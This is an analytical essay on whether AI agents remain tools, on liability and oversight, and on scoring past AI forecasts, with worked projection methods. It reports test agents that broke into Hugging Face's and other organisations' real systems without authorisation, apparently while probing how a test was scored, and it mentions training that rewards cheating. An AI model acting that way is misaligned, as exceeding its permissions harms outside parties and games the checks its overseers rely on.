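Companies have since moved in the direction Branwen predicted. In January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year. If Anyone Builds It lists similar promotion of agents by Microsoft, xAI and Google in the same year. Such announcements are partly advertising, but people did go on to use agents heavily, at least inside the AI companies.

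In October 2026 the typical OpenAI researcher ran almost 46 hours of agent work a day. Someone supervising all of it over an eight-hour day would have about ten and a half minutes for each hour of work. People can't approve every step at that ratio, so they have to choose which parts to check.

Drexler's forecast has a mixed record. As he predicted, companies sell AI as services and give most agents limited tasks, and successive models speed up AI research without rewriting themselves. But he expected services as different as translation and theorem proving to come from substantially distinct systems, and one general model now does both. A user can move such a model to a new kind of work by giving it a new instruction and a new permission. An agent can therefore go beyond its original task without anyone redesigning it, and a safety check made for the old task may not cover the new one.

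### Steps and aims in 2026

The clearest evidence against calling advanced AI a tool came from tests that went wrong. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations without authorisation during misconfigured tests.

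Both companies were testing cybersecurity skills, which normally involves breaking into practice systems, but the agents went beyond the systems they had permission to attack. We can't infer from these cases how often an agent repairing an online shop would do anything similar, but agents do sometimes act in ways their users didn't direct.

Other evidence supported the tool view. OpenAI wrote in September that people still set its research priorities, and its agents rarely did high-level planning. Many of the agents' successes on longer tasks had needed human help, and people still supervised the work that Claude led at Anthropic.

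People therefore still choose the aims of most work at these companies, while agents increasingly choose the steps. The word "tool" fits these agents fairly well in that people set their aims, but badly in that they choose their own steps. This division is also shifting, as the rapid rise in Claude's share of Anthropic's work shows.

Narayanan would significantly revise his view of the pace of AI if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025 or 2026, according to a comment in the online discussion *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*. Coding agents may be the closest thing to such an assistant. Yet even for OpenAI's researchers, who are expert users, agents still failed or needed help on more than half of their two-to-four-hour tasks in October.

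### What the tool view leaves out of a risk assessment

A risk assessment for a tool usually covers misuse, malfunction and overreliance. A chainsaw maker, for example, considers violent people, broken chains and careless owners. The Hugging Face break-in fits none of these categories well. No criminal directed the AI agents, and no customer relied on them, because they were still in testing. Malfunction comes closest, but the agents were skilfully doing something nobody had authorised.

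An assessment for agents has to start before release. It has to cover what the agent can access, such as networks, accounts and money, as well as how it behaves when something blocks it and what happens when many copies run together. Testing a single copy might never have revealed how hundreds of agents would act in the same attack.

Rare failures also matter more with agents than with chatbots. Suppose an agent does something seriously unauthorised in one of every 100,000 tasks. A tester who runs 1,000 tasks has a 99% chance of seeing nothing wrong, but a company that gives its agents 50,000 tasks a day should expect such an event about every two days. A person can reject a chatbot's dangerous advice, whereas an agent may have acted before anyone looks. Limits on access and approval for irreversible actions therefore do more good than a longer list of forbidden uses.

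### Purposes that present systems may not have

Some people make the opposite mistake and assume that today's agents have the purposes of imagined future ones, such as escaping human control or seizing power. According to METR, however, the agents in the Hugging Face attack seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scoring worked. An agent could break in for that reason within a single task, so the break-in alone is no evidence of a plan that outlasts the task.

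The theory behind the larger fears assumes that advanced AI has goals and acts in the world to achieve them. Karnofsky complained in 2012 that a much-cited paper by Steve Omohundro, which argues that advanced AI is likely to develop certain goals, made this assumption part of its definition of AI. The paper's conclusions therefore apply only to systems that fit the definition. Drexler adds that even a highly intelligent system can work on a limited task that ends, and have no reason to seek power afterwards.

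If Anyone Builds It disagrees, arguing that developers can't get docile tools just by wishing for them and that AI systems tend to become more "driven" as training makes them more effective. The cheating cases support the point about docility, because training can reward a model for cheating that its developers fail to notice. They give less support to the claim about drive, which is a projection, because each case happened within a single task. Researchers could look for stronger evidence by testing whether an agent carries an aim from one task into an unrelated one, or accepts a lower score now to gain more access later.

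Until such evidence exists, an assessor should record what an agent did separately from any theory about why it did it. The break-in at Hugging Face happened whatever the agents' purposes were, so a modest explanation of their motive is no reason to treat the incident as minor.

### Who answers for an agent

The rule about human responsibility can still apply where AI is not a tool, because people are already responsible for harm done by people and animals that make their own choices. In many countries, employers have to pay for harm that their employees cause at work, and owners have to pay for injuries that their dogs cause, without a court having to decide that an employee or a dog is a tool.

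Timaite and Castelle give a reason to insist on the rule most firmly when a company calls its product an agent. If the public accepts the label, people may blame an opaque neural network for harm instead of the company that built or deployed it. Their warning holds even for a product that does choose its own steps, because a company can describe those steps accurately and still owe compensation for the harm they cause.

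The more an agent decides, the less sense it makes to put all the responsibility on the user. Someone who hits a neighbour's window with a hammer can't reasonably blame the manufacturer. But a user who set clear limits had little control over an agent that broke them, so more of the responsibility belongs to the developer that trained the agent and the company that gave it access. If the user had switched off approval requests, some of it moves back to them.

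A person can be responsible for AI agents without being able to control them. A supervisor with ten minutes for each hour of agent work can't examine most of what the agents do. Branwen saw signs that operational pressure was leading the people who oversee American military drones to approve decisions without properly reviewing them. To be fair to the supervisor, an employer has to provide enough information to notice trouble, enough time to think about it and a way to stop the agents.

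Making developers pay for the harm their agents cause could also make it more likely that AI will remain a tool, because developers would have a reason to restrict access and keep people in charge of costly decisions. Governments could go further and ban the most autonomous systems. But a company that ignores such limits can gain an advantage over those that respect them, so the prediction that AI will remain a tool depends partly on governments enforcing the limits.

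## How earlier projections turned out

Since the 1950s, people have made many projections about AI that came with deadlines. Their record shows how far forecasters tend to miss, and in which direction. The prediction that AI will remain a tool has no deadline, so nobody can score it yet.

### How to keep score

A forecast can be scored only if it has a date and a measurable outcome, as "a model will score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025" does. "AI will transform medicine" has neither. The scorer also has to list the forecasts before looking at the results, because almost any long text about the future will contain a few correct predictions.

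FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) shows how generously a reader can judge a projection without such a list. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, was checking *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress for which it had supplied forecasts. In the scenario, "AI safety sympathizers" at the leading AI company lose their influence or their jobs in May 2027. FutureSearch presents as a parallel the US defence secretary's decision in February 2026 to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused some of the Pentagon's terms. The two events are similar, but the designation does not fulfil the prediction as written, which was about people losing influence or jobs within a company.

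Forecasts given as probabilities need a different kind of scoring. The Brier score squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events) had given this a 2.3% chance and experts had given it 8.6%, so their Brier scores are 0.95 and 0.84. A single bad score is weak evidence of poor forecasting because unlikely things do happen, so the scorer has to average over many questions.

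Forecasters should also be able to beat simple rules. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the first 38 questions to resolve from that tournament, which had 169 participants. Individual forecasters failed to beat two rules, "nothing changes" and "the current trend continues". The median of everyone's forecasts did much better than the typical individual but still didn't beat the trend rule, partly because many questions were about quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that didn't happen.

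### Simon's deadlines and Dreyfus's tree

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted in a 1957 lecture that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new mathematical theorem and write music that critics valued, and most psychological theories would take the form of computer programs. He published the lecture with Allen Newell the next year. In 1965 he predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

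The chess prediction came true in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. A theorem prover had settled the Robbins conjecture, an open problem in algebra, in 1996. Both achievements took about four times as long as Simon had allowed. The music prediction is too vague to score. The 1965 prediction was wrong by 1985 and is still wrong. The later success at chess didn't fulfill it, because Deep Blue could only play chess.

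Hubert Dreyfus had criticized this step from early successes to general ability in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965). He compared AI researchers to a man who climbs a tree and reports steady progress towards the moon. He later called the mistake the first-step fallacy, following the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. An early success is evidence of progress towards a goal only if the same method can reach that goal. Dreyfus thought that programs following explicit rules could not reach general ability, because human skill depends on a practical feel for what matters in a situation.

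Dreyfus was right about those programs, which did well in games and formal puzzles but badly with everyday language and common sense. Today's language models grew out of a different method. He was less accurate about chess, where he thought that strong players sense which moves deserve attention and that a machine searching through possible moves would struggle to match them. The program Mac Hack beat him in 1967, and Deep Blue later beat the world champion largely by searching. Dreyfus replied that in 1965 he had only described the chess programs of the day, which did play poorly, but many readers had taken his description as a forecast.

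The argument also doesn't help us tell methods that will stall from methods that will keep improving. It would have applied just as well in 2019 to GPT-2, an early language model that wrote a few plausible paragraphs, yet the same method went on to produce coding agents. By 1992 Dreyfus saw more promise in neural networks, but he still doubted that they would generalise as people do without a human-like body and human needs. The fallacy he described is a good reason to ask for evidence that a method will keep working, but it isn't evidence that the method will stop.

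### Armstrong and Sotala's collection

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined a collection of 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of those dates fell 15 to 25 years after the prediction, which is conveniently close enough to be exciting but too far away to be checked soon. The predictions disagreed widely, and the failed ones looked much like those that hadn't yet failed.

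Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' dates were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. In 2016, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts found that this result came from a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. They had thought one column showed whether each person was an expert, but it recorded how the person had arrived at the prediction. The clustering at 15 to 25 years doesn't depend on that column.

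A forecast's resemblance to past failures is a reason to distrust it, but doesn't prove that its date is wrong. Someone who said "15 to 25 years" in 2012 was predicting human-level AI between 2027 and 2037, so nobody can score that forecast yet. Forecasts about the next year or two are much more useful for measuring errors.

### Expert panels and surveys

Participants in the 2022 tournament greatly underestimated AI progress. Across the olympiad question and three benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. The same people were too optimistic about climate technology, so they weren't simply slow to believe in new technology. Superforecasters expected direct air capture to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but it removed 0.01 million.

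The institute's later panel made a similar mistake about AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI*, the panel forecast the best model's score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The benchmark's problems change over time, so later models could score lower, but the institute will count the best score as at least 33%.

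Mathematics produced the biggest surprise. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the panel's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are among the most famous open problems in mathematics. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) cites a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers whose median date for this was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed a solution to one of the problems, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, though mathematicians may need years to confirm it. Todd had given such a solution a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

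A survey that recruited mainly people who follow AI closely had a very different result. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores the forecasts of 421 respondents, half of whom expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. The last column of the table divides the actual change by the change the median respondent predicted, so 1 is a perfect forecast and anything higher means the predicted change was too small.

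| Question for the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | Actual change / predicted change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.6 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 2.3 |
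| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 0.1 |

The respondents forecast benchmark scores well overall. Their overestimate for SWE-bench Verified may partly reflect the benchmark's faulty tasks, though Epoch AI points out that the many models it ran had together solved 87% of the problems. Their forecasts of revenue and public concern were much further off. The revenue figure they started from was out of date, but correcting it would not have made their forecasts accurate. The boldest of them assumed revenue would triple, which gives $19.2 billion from the true starting point of about $6.4 billion.

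### The grading of AI 2027

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described month by month how AI systems might automate coding, then AI research, and reach superintelligence by the end of 2027. They later added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year, while their median dates were somewhat later. This matters for scoring the forecast, because someone can think 2027 is the most likely year and still expect a later date.

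*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) compares the numbers in the project's own AI 2027 scenario with events and concludes that reality was moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The scenario's takeoff starts 21 months after publication. At the slower pace, it would start after about 32 months (21 / 0.65), in late 2027, and end in mid-2029.

The 65% is an average of very different results. The scenario predicted that the best SWE-bench Verified score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The graders averaged by category because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power. Weighting each prediction equally would have given a mean of 75% or a median of 84%.

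AI's contribution to research speed was the weakest category, at 17%. One of the graders explained in an exchange on Second Thoughts that the figure was low mostly because the team had since lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping at the start. A lower starting point makes the later level look far behind, even if it has been rising as fast as predicted.

AI Futures Project graded the scenario again in August 2026 and estimated that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. Events had caught up in some respects, but the two grades aren't fully comparable because the second left out older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. AI Futures Project also recorded clear misses. In the scenario, China's government brings its AI companies together in a national project in mid-2026, but the group saw no sign of this. The largest numerical error was predicting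 far more public attention to AI than there was.

In the newest comparison, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues concluded on 10 November that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. That put this one measure five months ahead of the scenario. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had implied less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November.

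But the 1.7 rests on METR's uncertain estimates that the pace of progress had doubled and that AI caused about 80% of the change (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7). If progress were only 1.3 times as fast, which METR considers possible, the same calculation would give 1.2. The result is therefore strong evidence against their August model only if METR's central estimates are roughly right, and it doesn't mean that AI in general is five months ahead.

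### Models that depend on one assumption

Critics of *AI 2027* concentrated on the mathematical model behind its dates. One version let each doubling of the time horizon take less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time, the total for infinitely many doublings is

4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months

The horizon then becomes infinite after 40 months, whether it starts at one minute or one day. The critics objected that such an assumption largely determines the answer, and that a model with several hand-set parameters can fit almost any date. Defenders replied that the model was a check on a broader view and had never been its source. Lifland accepted some of the criticisms.

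This kind of assumption is hard to test early, because a curve that bends upwards can fit a year of data well and still be far off soon afterwards. In February 2026, AI Futures Project found that METR's 80% horizon was almost exactly on one of the model's central curves, at 1.04 times its pace. (The graph published with the scenario showed a faster curve by mistake, and against that one the pace was 0.66.) But on the same central curve, the horizon would reach about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. Naam's estimate for October, based on benchmark scores, was almost nine hours, about a thirteenth of that.

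AI Futures Project had already rebuilt its model before that grading. *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the previous version had, largely because the group now expected AI to speed up research less in the meantime. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that the group changed that assumption in the wrong direction.

A forecast of slow progress can depend just as heavily on one number. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra estimated when developers would have enough computing power to train transformative AI, and her median was around 2050. According to a later review by Scott Alexander, quoted in a comment on LessWrong's copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, she was close on spending and the price of computing but assumed that better methods would improve efficiency by 30% a year, when the true figure was about 200%. Over five years,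 30% annual growth multiplies efficiency by 3.7, while 200% growth multiplies it by 243.

### Schrittwieser's working day

In September 2025, Julian Schrittwieser, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that AI models would be able to work on their own for a full eight-hour day by the middle of 2026 (*2025 in AI predictions*). He did not specify a success rate, so whether the prediction came true depends on the rate chosen.

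Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 12 hours on METR's tasks in February 2026, so his projection came true months early at that success rate. He was probably wrong at 80%, since Todd reports that models reached only three hours in April. As late as October, OpenAI's agents completed only about a third of the company's own four-to-eight-hour research tasks without help, so he was wrong on those tasks even at 50%.

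He also expected AI to match human experts by the end of 2026, according to Learning Library's summary of a video about his forecasts. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that graders rated GPT-5.2's work as good as or better than a professional's in about 71% of comparisons on GDPval, its test of tasks from 44 occupations. That meets the prediction for well-described tasks that a grader can judge by looking at the result, but it doesn't show that a company could give a model an expert's job.

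### Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI

In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with abilities matching or exceeding those of Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* argued that such AI should at least be able to do virtually all AI research without human help, and most white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. If AI obviously can't do these things by the start of July 2027, the forecast has failed. The Redwood researcher gave the forecast a 6% chance of coming true.

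Anthropic had published no intermediate milestones, so Redwood derived some by working backwards from powerful AI arriving in March 2027. The table compares those milestones with the nearest published results.

| Date on Redwood's path | Needed by then | Nearest result |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | AI completes most tasks that take an engineer a day | 13% of OpenAI's four-to-eight-hour research tasks |
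| September 2026 | AI completes most tasks that take an engineer many months | 35% of OpenAI's four-to-eight-hour research tasks in October |
| December 2026 | AI does virtually all research engineering | METR found in November that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the core of model training on its own |

By this comparison, progress is far behind the forecast. The path also required AI to make engineers almost three times as productive by June 2026, and the evidence on that is mixed. According to AI Futures Project, Anthropic's staff estimated in an internal survey in April that AI sped up their coding four times on average, but AI Futures Project thinks they probably exaggerated. Redwood's path isn't Anthropic's own, and a sudden jump could still make the forecast come true, but it would have to be enormous. Even Lifland and colleagues, after their November update,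 expect AI that can replace human researchers at some point in 2027, and they see a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028.

If Anthropic meant a probability of about 50%, one failure would be only weak evidence of poor judgement. Redwood Research thinks the company should still admit the failure and revise its views. Amodei also made a shorter-term prediction, that AI would write 90% of code by September 2025. Redwood judged that it hadn't come true, and Anthropic reported that AI wrote just over 80% of the code it merged in May 2026.

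A sceptical forecast was also wrong. A researcher at Redwood extended METR's trend and projected that models would reach a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of three hours by the end of 2026. Models reached both by May, more than half a year early, but the researcher's scepticism about powerful AI is still probably right.

### Forecasts that moved later

Many predicted dates for AI milestones moved later during 2025. FutureSearch tracked the *AI 2027* forecasters' median dates for an AI that outperforms the best engineers at coding. By January 2026, Kokotajlo's date had slipped to late 2029 and Lifland's to early 2032. In April, both moved about a year and a half earlier. FutureSearch, the most cautious of the group, moved its own date from 2032 to 2031.

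On the forecasting platform Metaculus, the typical date for "weakly general AI" was around 2026 during much of 2024. By July 2026 it was August 2028, so forecasters still expected the event to be about two years away. The question's requirements may explain some of this delay. A single system has to pass a demanding conversation test, do well on school mathematics and language puzzles, and learn an old video game from limited play. AI companies have little reason to run that exact combination of tests, so the date may partly reflect how long it will take for someone to run them.

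Longer-range forecasts have instead moved earlier. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* estimates that the median expert date for artificial general intelligence went from about 2060 to about 2033 in six years. It also reports that Metaculus forecasts in February 2026 put the chance at 25% by 2029 and 50% by 2033. These forecasts use different definitions, so the comparison is rough. The dates have shifted by several years within months, which shows that they are sensitive to each new result, and long-term plans should allow for further shifts in either direction.

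### Scores against practical effects

These cases suggest that people underestimate progress on benchmarks and overestimate its practical effect. Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who similarly says that models become more impressive at the rate predicted by people with short timelines and more useful at the rate predicted by people with long ones.

The accuracy of earlier projections varied by forecaster. Superforecasters, academic researchers and the institute's expert panel expected slower progress than occurred. The 2025 survey's respondents were about right, and *AI 2027* predicted faster progress on SWE-bench Verified than occurred. Todd admits two errors that made his own forecasts too slow. He placed many of them halfway between the faster trend since 2024 and the older one, and he treated a rise from 2% to 4% as small when, early on an exponential, it represents as much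 progress as a rise from 10% to 20%.

Several forecasts of AI revenue and use were too low. In a forecast separate from the 2025 survey, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined yearly revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and Todd reports that they passed $100 billion in July. In *AI 2027*, the largest AI company has a yearly revenue rate of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's actual rate was about $65 billion. Most forecasters Todd compares expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual share was 5.7%.

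Some projections overestimated what AI could do without supervision. Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, said in 2025 that AI would probably do any screen-based job better than a person by 2026, but OpenAI's task records show it falling far short of that. The developers in METR's first trial expected AI to save them time, but it slowed them down. Respondents also overestimated public concern. Most forecasters expected AI to have little effect on economy-wide output and employment by now, and Todd says they were right.

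Forecasters of AI's practical effect have underestimated how much people would pay for AI that still needs supervision, and the boldest expected it to stop needing supervision sooner than it has. Todd's rule is that what company leaders promise in six months arrives in six to 18 months. That fits Amodei's claim about code fairly well, but it understates how late the forecasts about whole jobs have been.

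### A small and selected record

The evidence is thin. It consists of four AI questions from the 2022 tournament, seven rows from one survey, 15 numbers from one scenario and a handful of individual claims. Nearly all of them cover 2022 to 2026, and many missed because they did not foresee that progress would speed up around 2024, so those misses are closer to one piece of evidence than to many. Several of the scorers were also grading their own forecasts.

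Checking forecasts before their target dates also overrepresents those that predicted too little progress. The forecast of 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro by 2030 counts as too low because a model has already reached that score. If the forecast had been too high, nobody could confirm that until 2030.

The same thing happens when AI models do the forecasting. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) asked six models to date scientific advances. Every model's forecasts were late on average, by between 5 and 36 months. But the list included only advances that had happened by March 2026. A forecaster who gives an advance a fair chance of arriving after that month will look late, because the list leaves out the advances that did take longer.

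Accuracy over a year or two doesn't show whom to trust about later decades. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found practically no correlation between people's accuracy on the short-term questions and the probability they gave to a catastrophe by 2100.

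## Moving between present and future step by step

A forecaster's short-term record is a poor guide to how well they predict later decades, so a reader also has to check the reasoning behind each projection. The reader can start from a measured fact and work towards a claim about later systems, or start from the claim and work out what people should already see if it is on course.

### Going forward

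1. State the measured fact and its conditions, including who measured it, on which tasks, with which harness and budget, and what counted as success.
2. State the trend and its range. Use at least two growth rates that the data allow, because a single rate produces a single date and hides the uncertainty.
3. List the causes that have to continue, such as growth in computing power, and say what could interrupt each one.
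4. Convert the result into the work that matters. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude, so a figure for software may be far off for another job.
5. Ask what might newly appear, such as an ability with no score yet or a new training method. Give it a separate probability, since the trend contains no information about it.
6. Check whether the description still fits. A system that people call a tool today may choose its own steps by the projected date, which changes the risks to plan for.

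### OpenAI's day-long tasks, going forward

OpenAI estimates that the share of four-to-eight-hour research tasks its agents completed successfully without help rose from 13% in March 2026 to 35% in October. An AI classifier judged the results, and researchers chose which tasks to give the agents.

Log-odds avoid the problem that a straight line through these figures eventually passes 100%. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds:

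log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

| | Success rate | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 13% | 0.15 to 1 | −1.90 |
| October 2026 | 35% | 0.54 to 1 | −0.62 |
| Target | 80% | 4 to 1 | 1.39 |

The log-odds rose by 1.28 in seven months, or 0.18 a month. They have to rise by another 2.01 for agents to reach 80%. That would take about 11 months at the same rate, until September 2027, or 22 months at half the rate, until August 2028.

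| | Same rate | Half the rate | No further growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | 48% | 41% | 35% |
| April 2027 | 62% | 48% | 35% |
| October 2027 | 83% | 62% | 35% |

These dates depend on several assumptions:

- Researchers keep handing over the same mix of tasks.
- The log-odds rise steadily. Any two points lie on a straight line, so the data can't show whether the trend is bending.
- Computing power and methods keep improving, and no long pause interrupts the work.
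- The classifier stays equally strict.

The task mix is the weakest of these. If changes in delegation explain half of the rise in log-odds, agents would have scored only 22% in October on the March mix of tasks, and they would need another 29 months, until March 2029, to reach 80%. A shift towards harder tasks would have the opposite effect.

OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks provide a check. Success on them rose from 23% to 46%, or 0.15 a month in log-odds, and at that rate would reach 80% in about ten months. Success on the longer tasks is rising faster. If both rates continue, agents will succeed more often at the longer tasks than at the shorter ones from around the end of 2027, which would be odd unless researchers were picking unusually easy long tasks. September 2027 is therefore better treated as the early end of the range than as its centre.

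Even an 80% success rate on individual tasks wouldn't mean that agents could do whole research projects. If each project consisted of 20 such tasks in a row, an agent that couldn't fix its failures would finish only about 1% of them.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay by a team based mainly at Princeton, offers a more direct test. The team took the main questions of two unpublished AI papers and gave each to an AI agent, with six days and thousands of dollars for computing. The researchers who had written the original papers reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. The agents proposed some impressive directions but dropped them after trying them on poor or synthetic data, and both stopped with more than half of their budget for model use unspent. Two cases are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own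 approach. Still, the agents failed to judge which directions deserved more work, a skill that success rates on separate tasks don't measure.

At an 80% success rate, the word "tool" would also fit the agent less well. A researcher who expects an agent to fail two times in three will check everything. If the agent succeeds 80% of the time and the researcher gives it 20 tasks a week, about four will fail, and the researcher will have to find them among the 16 good results.

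### Going back

Working backward from the future to the present starts with a claim that has a date and a measurable outcome. The reader lists what would have to be true some months earlier for the claim to hold, picks the signs that would probably be missing if the claim were wrong, and looks for them.

Some signs are much more informative than others. Suppose a reader gives a claim a 50% chance. A sign that appears 90% of the time when such a claim is on course, and 80% of the time when it isn't, raises the chance only to 53%. If the figures are 70% and 20%, the chance rises to 78%.

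The amount of work that agents do is a weak sign that they have become more reliable. OpenAI (2026) reported that until June its agents' total running time was below that of human labour, and that by mid-August agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every human workday. But researchers with more computing power can launch more agents even if the agents are no more reliable.

For the claim that agents will complete 80% of OpenAI's four-to-eight-hour tasks by September 2027, better signs are available:

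- The overall rate should be about 62% in April 2027.
- Success should rise within each kind of work. If every kind improves at 0.18 a month, success at writing inference code goes from 25% to about 50% by April.
- People should step in less often. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that agents had already taken over some troubleshooting from internal support teams, and that researchers were using human-run support less. Further falls would be useful evidence because they don't depend on the classifier.

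The April figure can also show that the projection is wrong. The cut-offs below are halfway between the predictions, so they are fair only if the measurement is accurate to within about six points.

| Overall rate in April 2027, with a similar task mix | What it means for the projection |
|---|---|
| Above 55% | September 2027 is still plausible |
| 42% to 55% | The full rate has failed, and August 2028 is the better guide |
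| Below 42% | Both rates have failed |

The overall rate could also reach 62% because researchers hand over more monitoring to the agents. If success at inference code is still 25%, the claim about the agents' ability will be wrong even though the predicted rate was right. Outsiders could tell why the rate rose only if OpenAI again published results by kind of task.

The same method works for OpenAI's bolder goal of an automated researcher by March 2028. According to KultureGeek's *OpenAI affirme disposer d'un stagiaire de recherche automatisé*, an autonomous researcher would have to spot important problems and choose the next experiment, and OpenAI offers no outside test showing that it will meet its target. If the target is realistic, models should already be contributing some ideas of their own.

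There are slight signs of this. Infobae reports that OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with all the central ideas for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some of them had developed ideas in conversation with Codex. One credited it with key insights, and another said his own idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training (the training that follows pretraining) and safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. If the projection is on course, models should be contributing ideas in those areas too by spring 2027, including some developed without a researcher guiding the conversation.

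### Combining methods that disagree

Before combining forecasts, a reader has to check that they predict the same thing. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for RAND, a US policy research organisation, reviews the main forecasting methods. Language models drafted most of the text, and the researchers corrected it and checked the citations. The report describes a 2023 survey in which AI researchers' median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. It also distinguishes between when an ability first exists, when it is widely used and when it affects society, so a forecast of human-level AI by 2030 and an economist's forecast of no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

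Methods can disagree even when they predict the same thing from the same data. OpenAI's four percentages imply that the length of task agents complete 80% of the time was about 16 minutes in October and was doubling every 19 months. At that pace, it reaches 5.7 hours, the middle of the four-to-eight-hour group, in October 2033. The log-odds method gave September 2027. Both calculations are correct, but the log-odds method extrapolates the success rate at a fixed task length, while this one extrapolates the task length at a fixed success rate.

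A range from 2027 to 2033 accurately reflects this disagreement but doesn't show which dates are more likely. Adding weights can show this. The weights and chances in this table are invented, and only the dates come from the calculations.

| Method | Reaches 80% | Weight | Chance of 80% by the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same rate in log-odds | September 2027 | 50% | 65% |
| Half the rate | August 2028 | 30% | 15% |
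| Task length doubles every 19 months | October 2033 | 20% | 2% |

Multiplying each chance by its weight and adding the results gives 37%. Swapping the first two weights gives 27%, so reporting the answer more precisely than "roughly a quarter to two-fifths" would be misleading. Averaging the dates would be a mistake, because the weighted average falls in early 2029, which none of the methods predicts.

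Sarma and colleagues find that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates, and they think this consistency strengthens the signal. It does, but less than it would if the methods were independent. Survey respondents and market bettors see the same AI model releases, and many of them read the same METR charts.

### Scenarios to 2030

When nobody can defend a set of weights, planners can use scenarios instead. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) describe four classes of scenario, all of which they consider plausible, in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a working paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

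| Scenario | What leading AI can do in 2030 | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | A range of tasks that take people hours, with unreliable results | Write detailed instructions, supply context and review the work |
| Progress slows | Well-defined tasks that take people hours or days | Define the tasks and review important decisions |
| Progress continues | Many professional computer tasks that might take a person a month | Set the direction and the limits |
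| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people at mental work and revise its own plans | Work alongside AI where necessary |

The paper gives no probabilities, and the experts consulted for it had little confidence that they could predict the pace of progress. Each class has variants, such as capable AI that works only on computers or that can't keep learning. A planner can use these variants to prepare for uneven progress.

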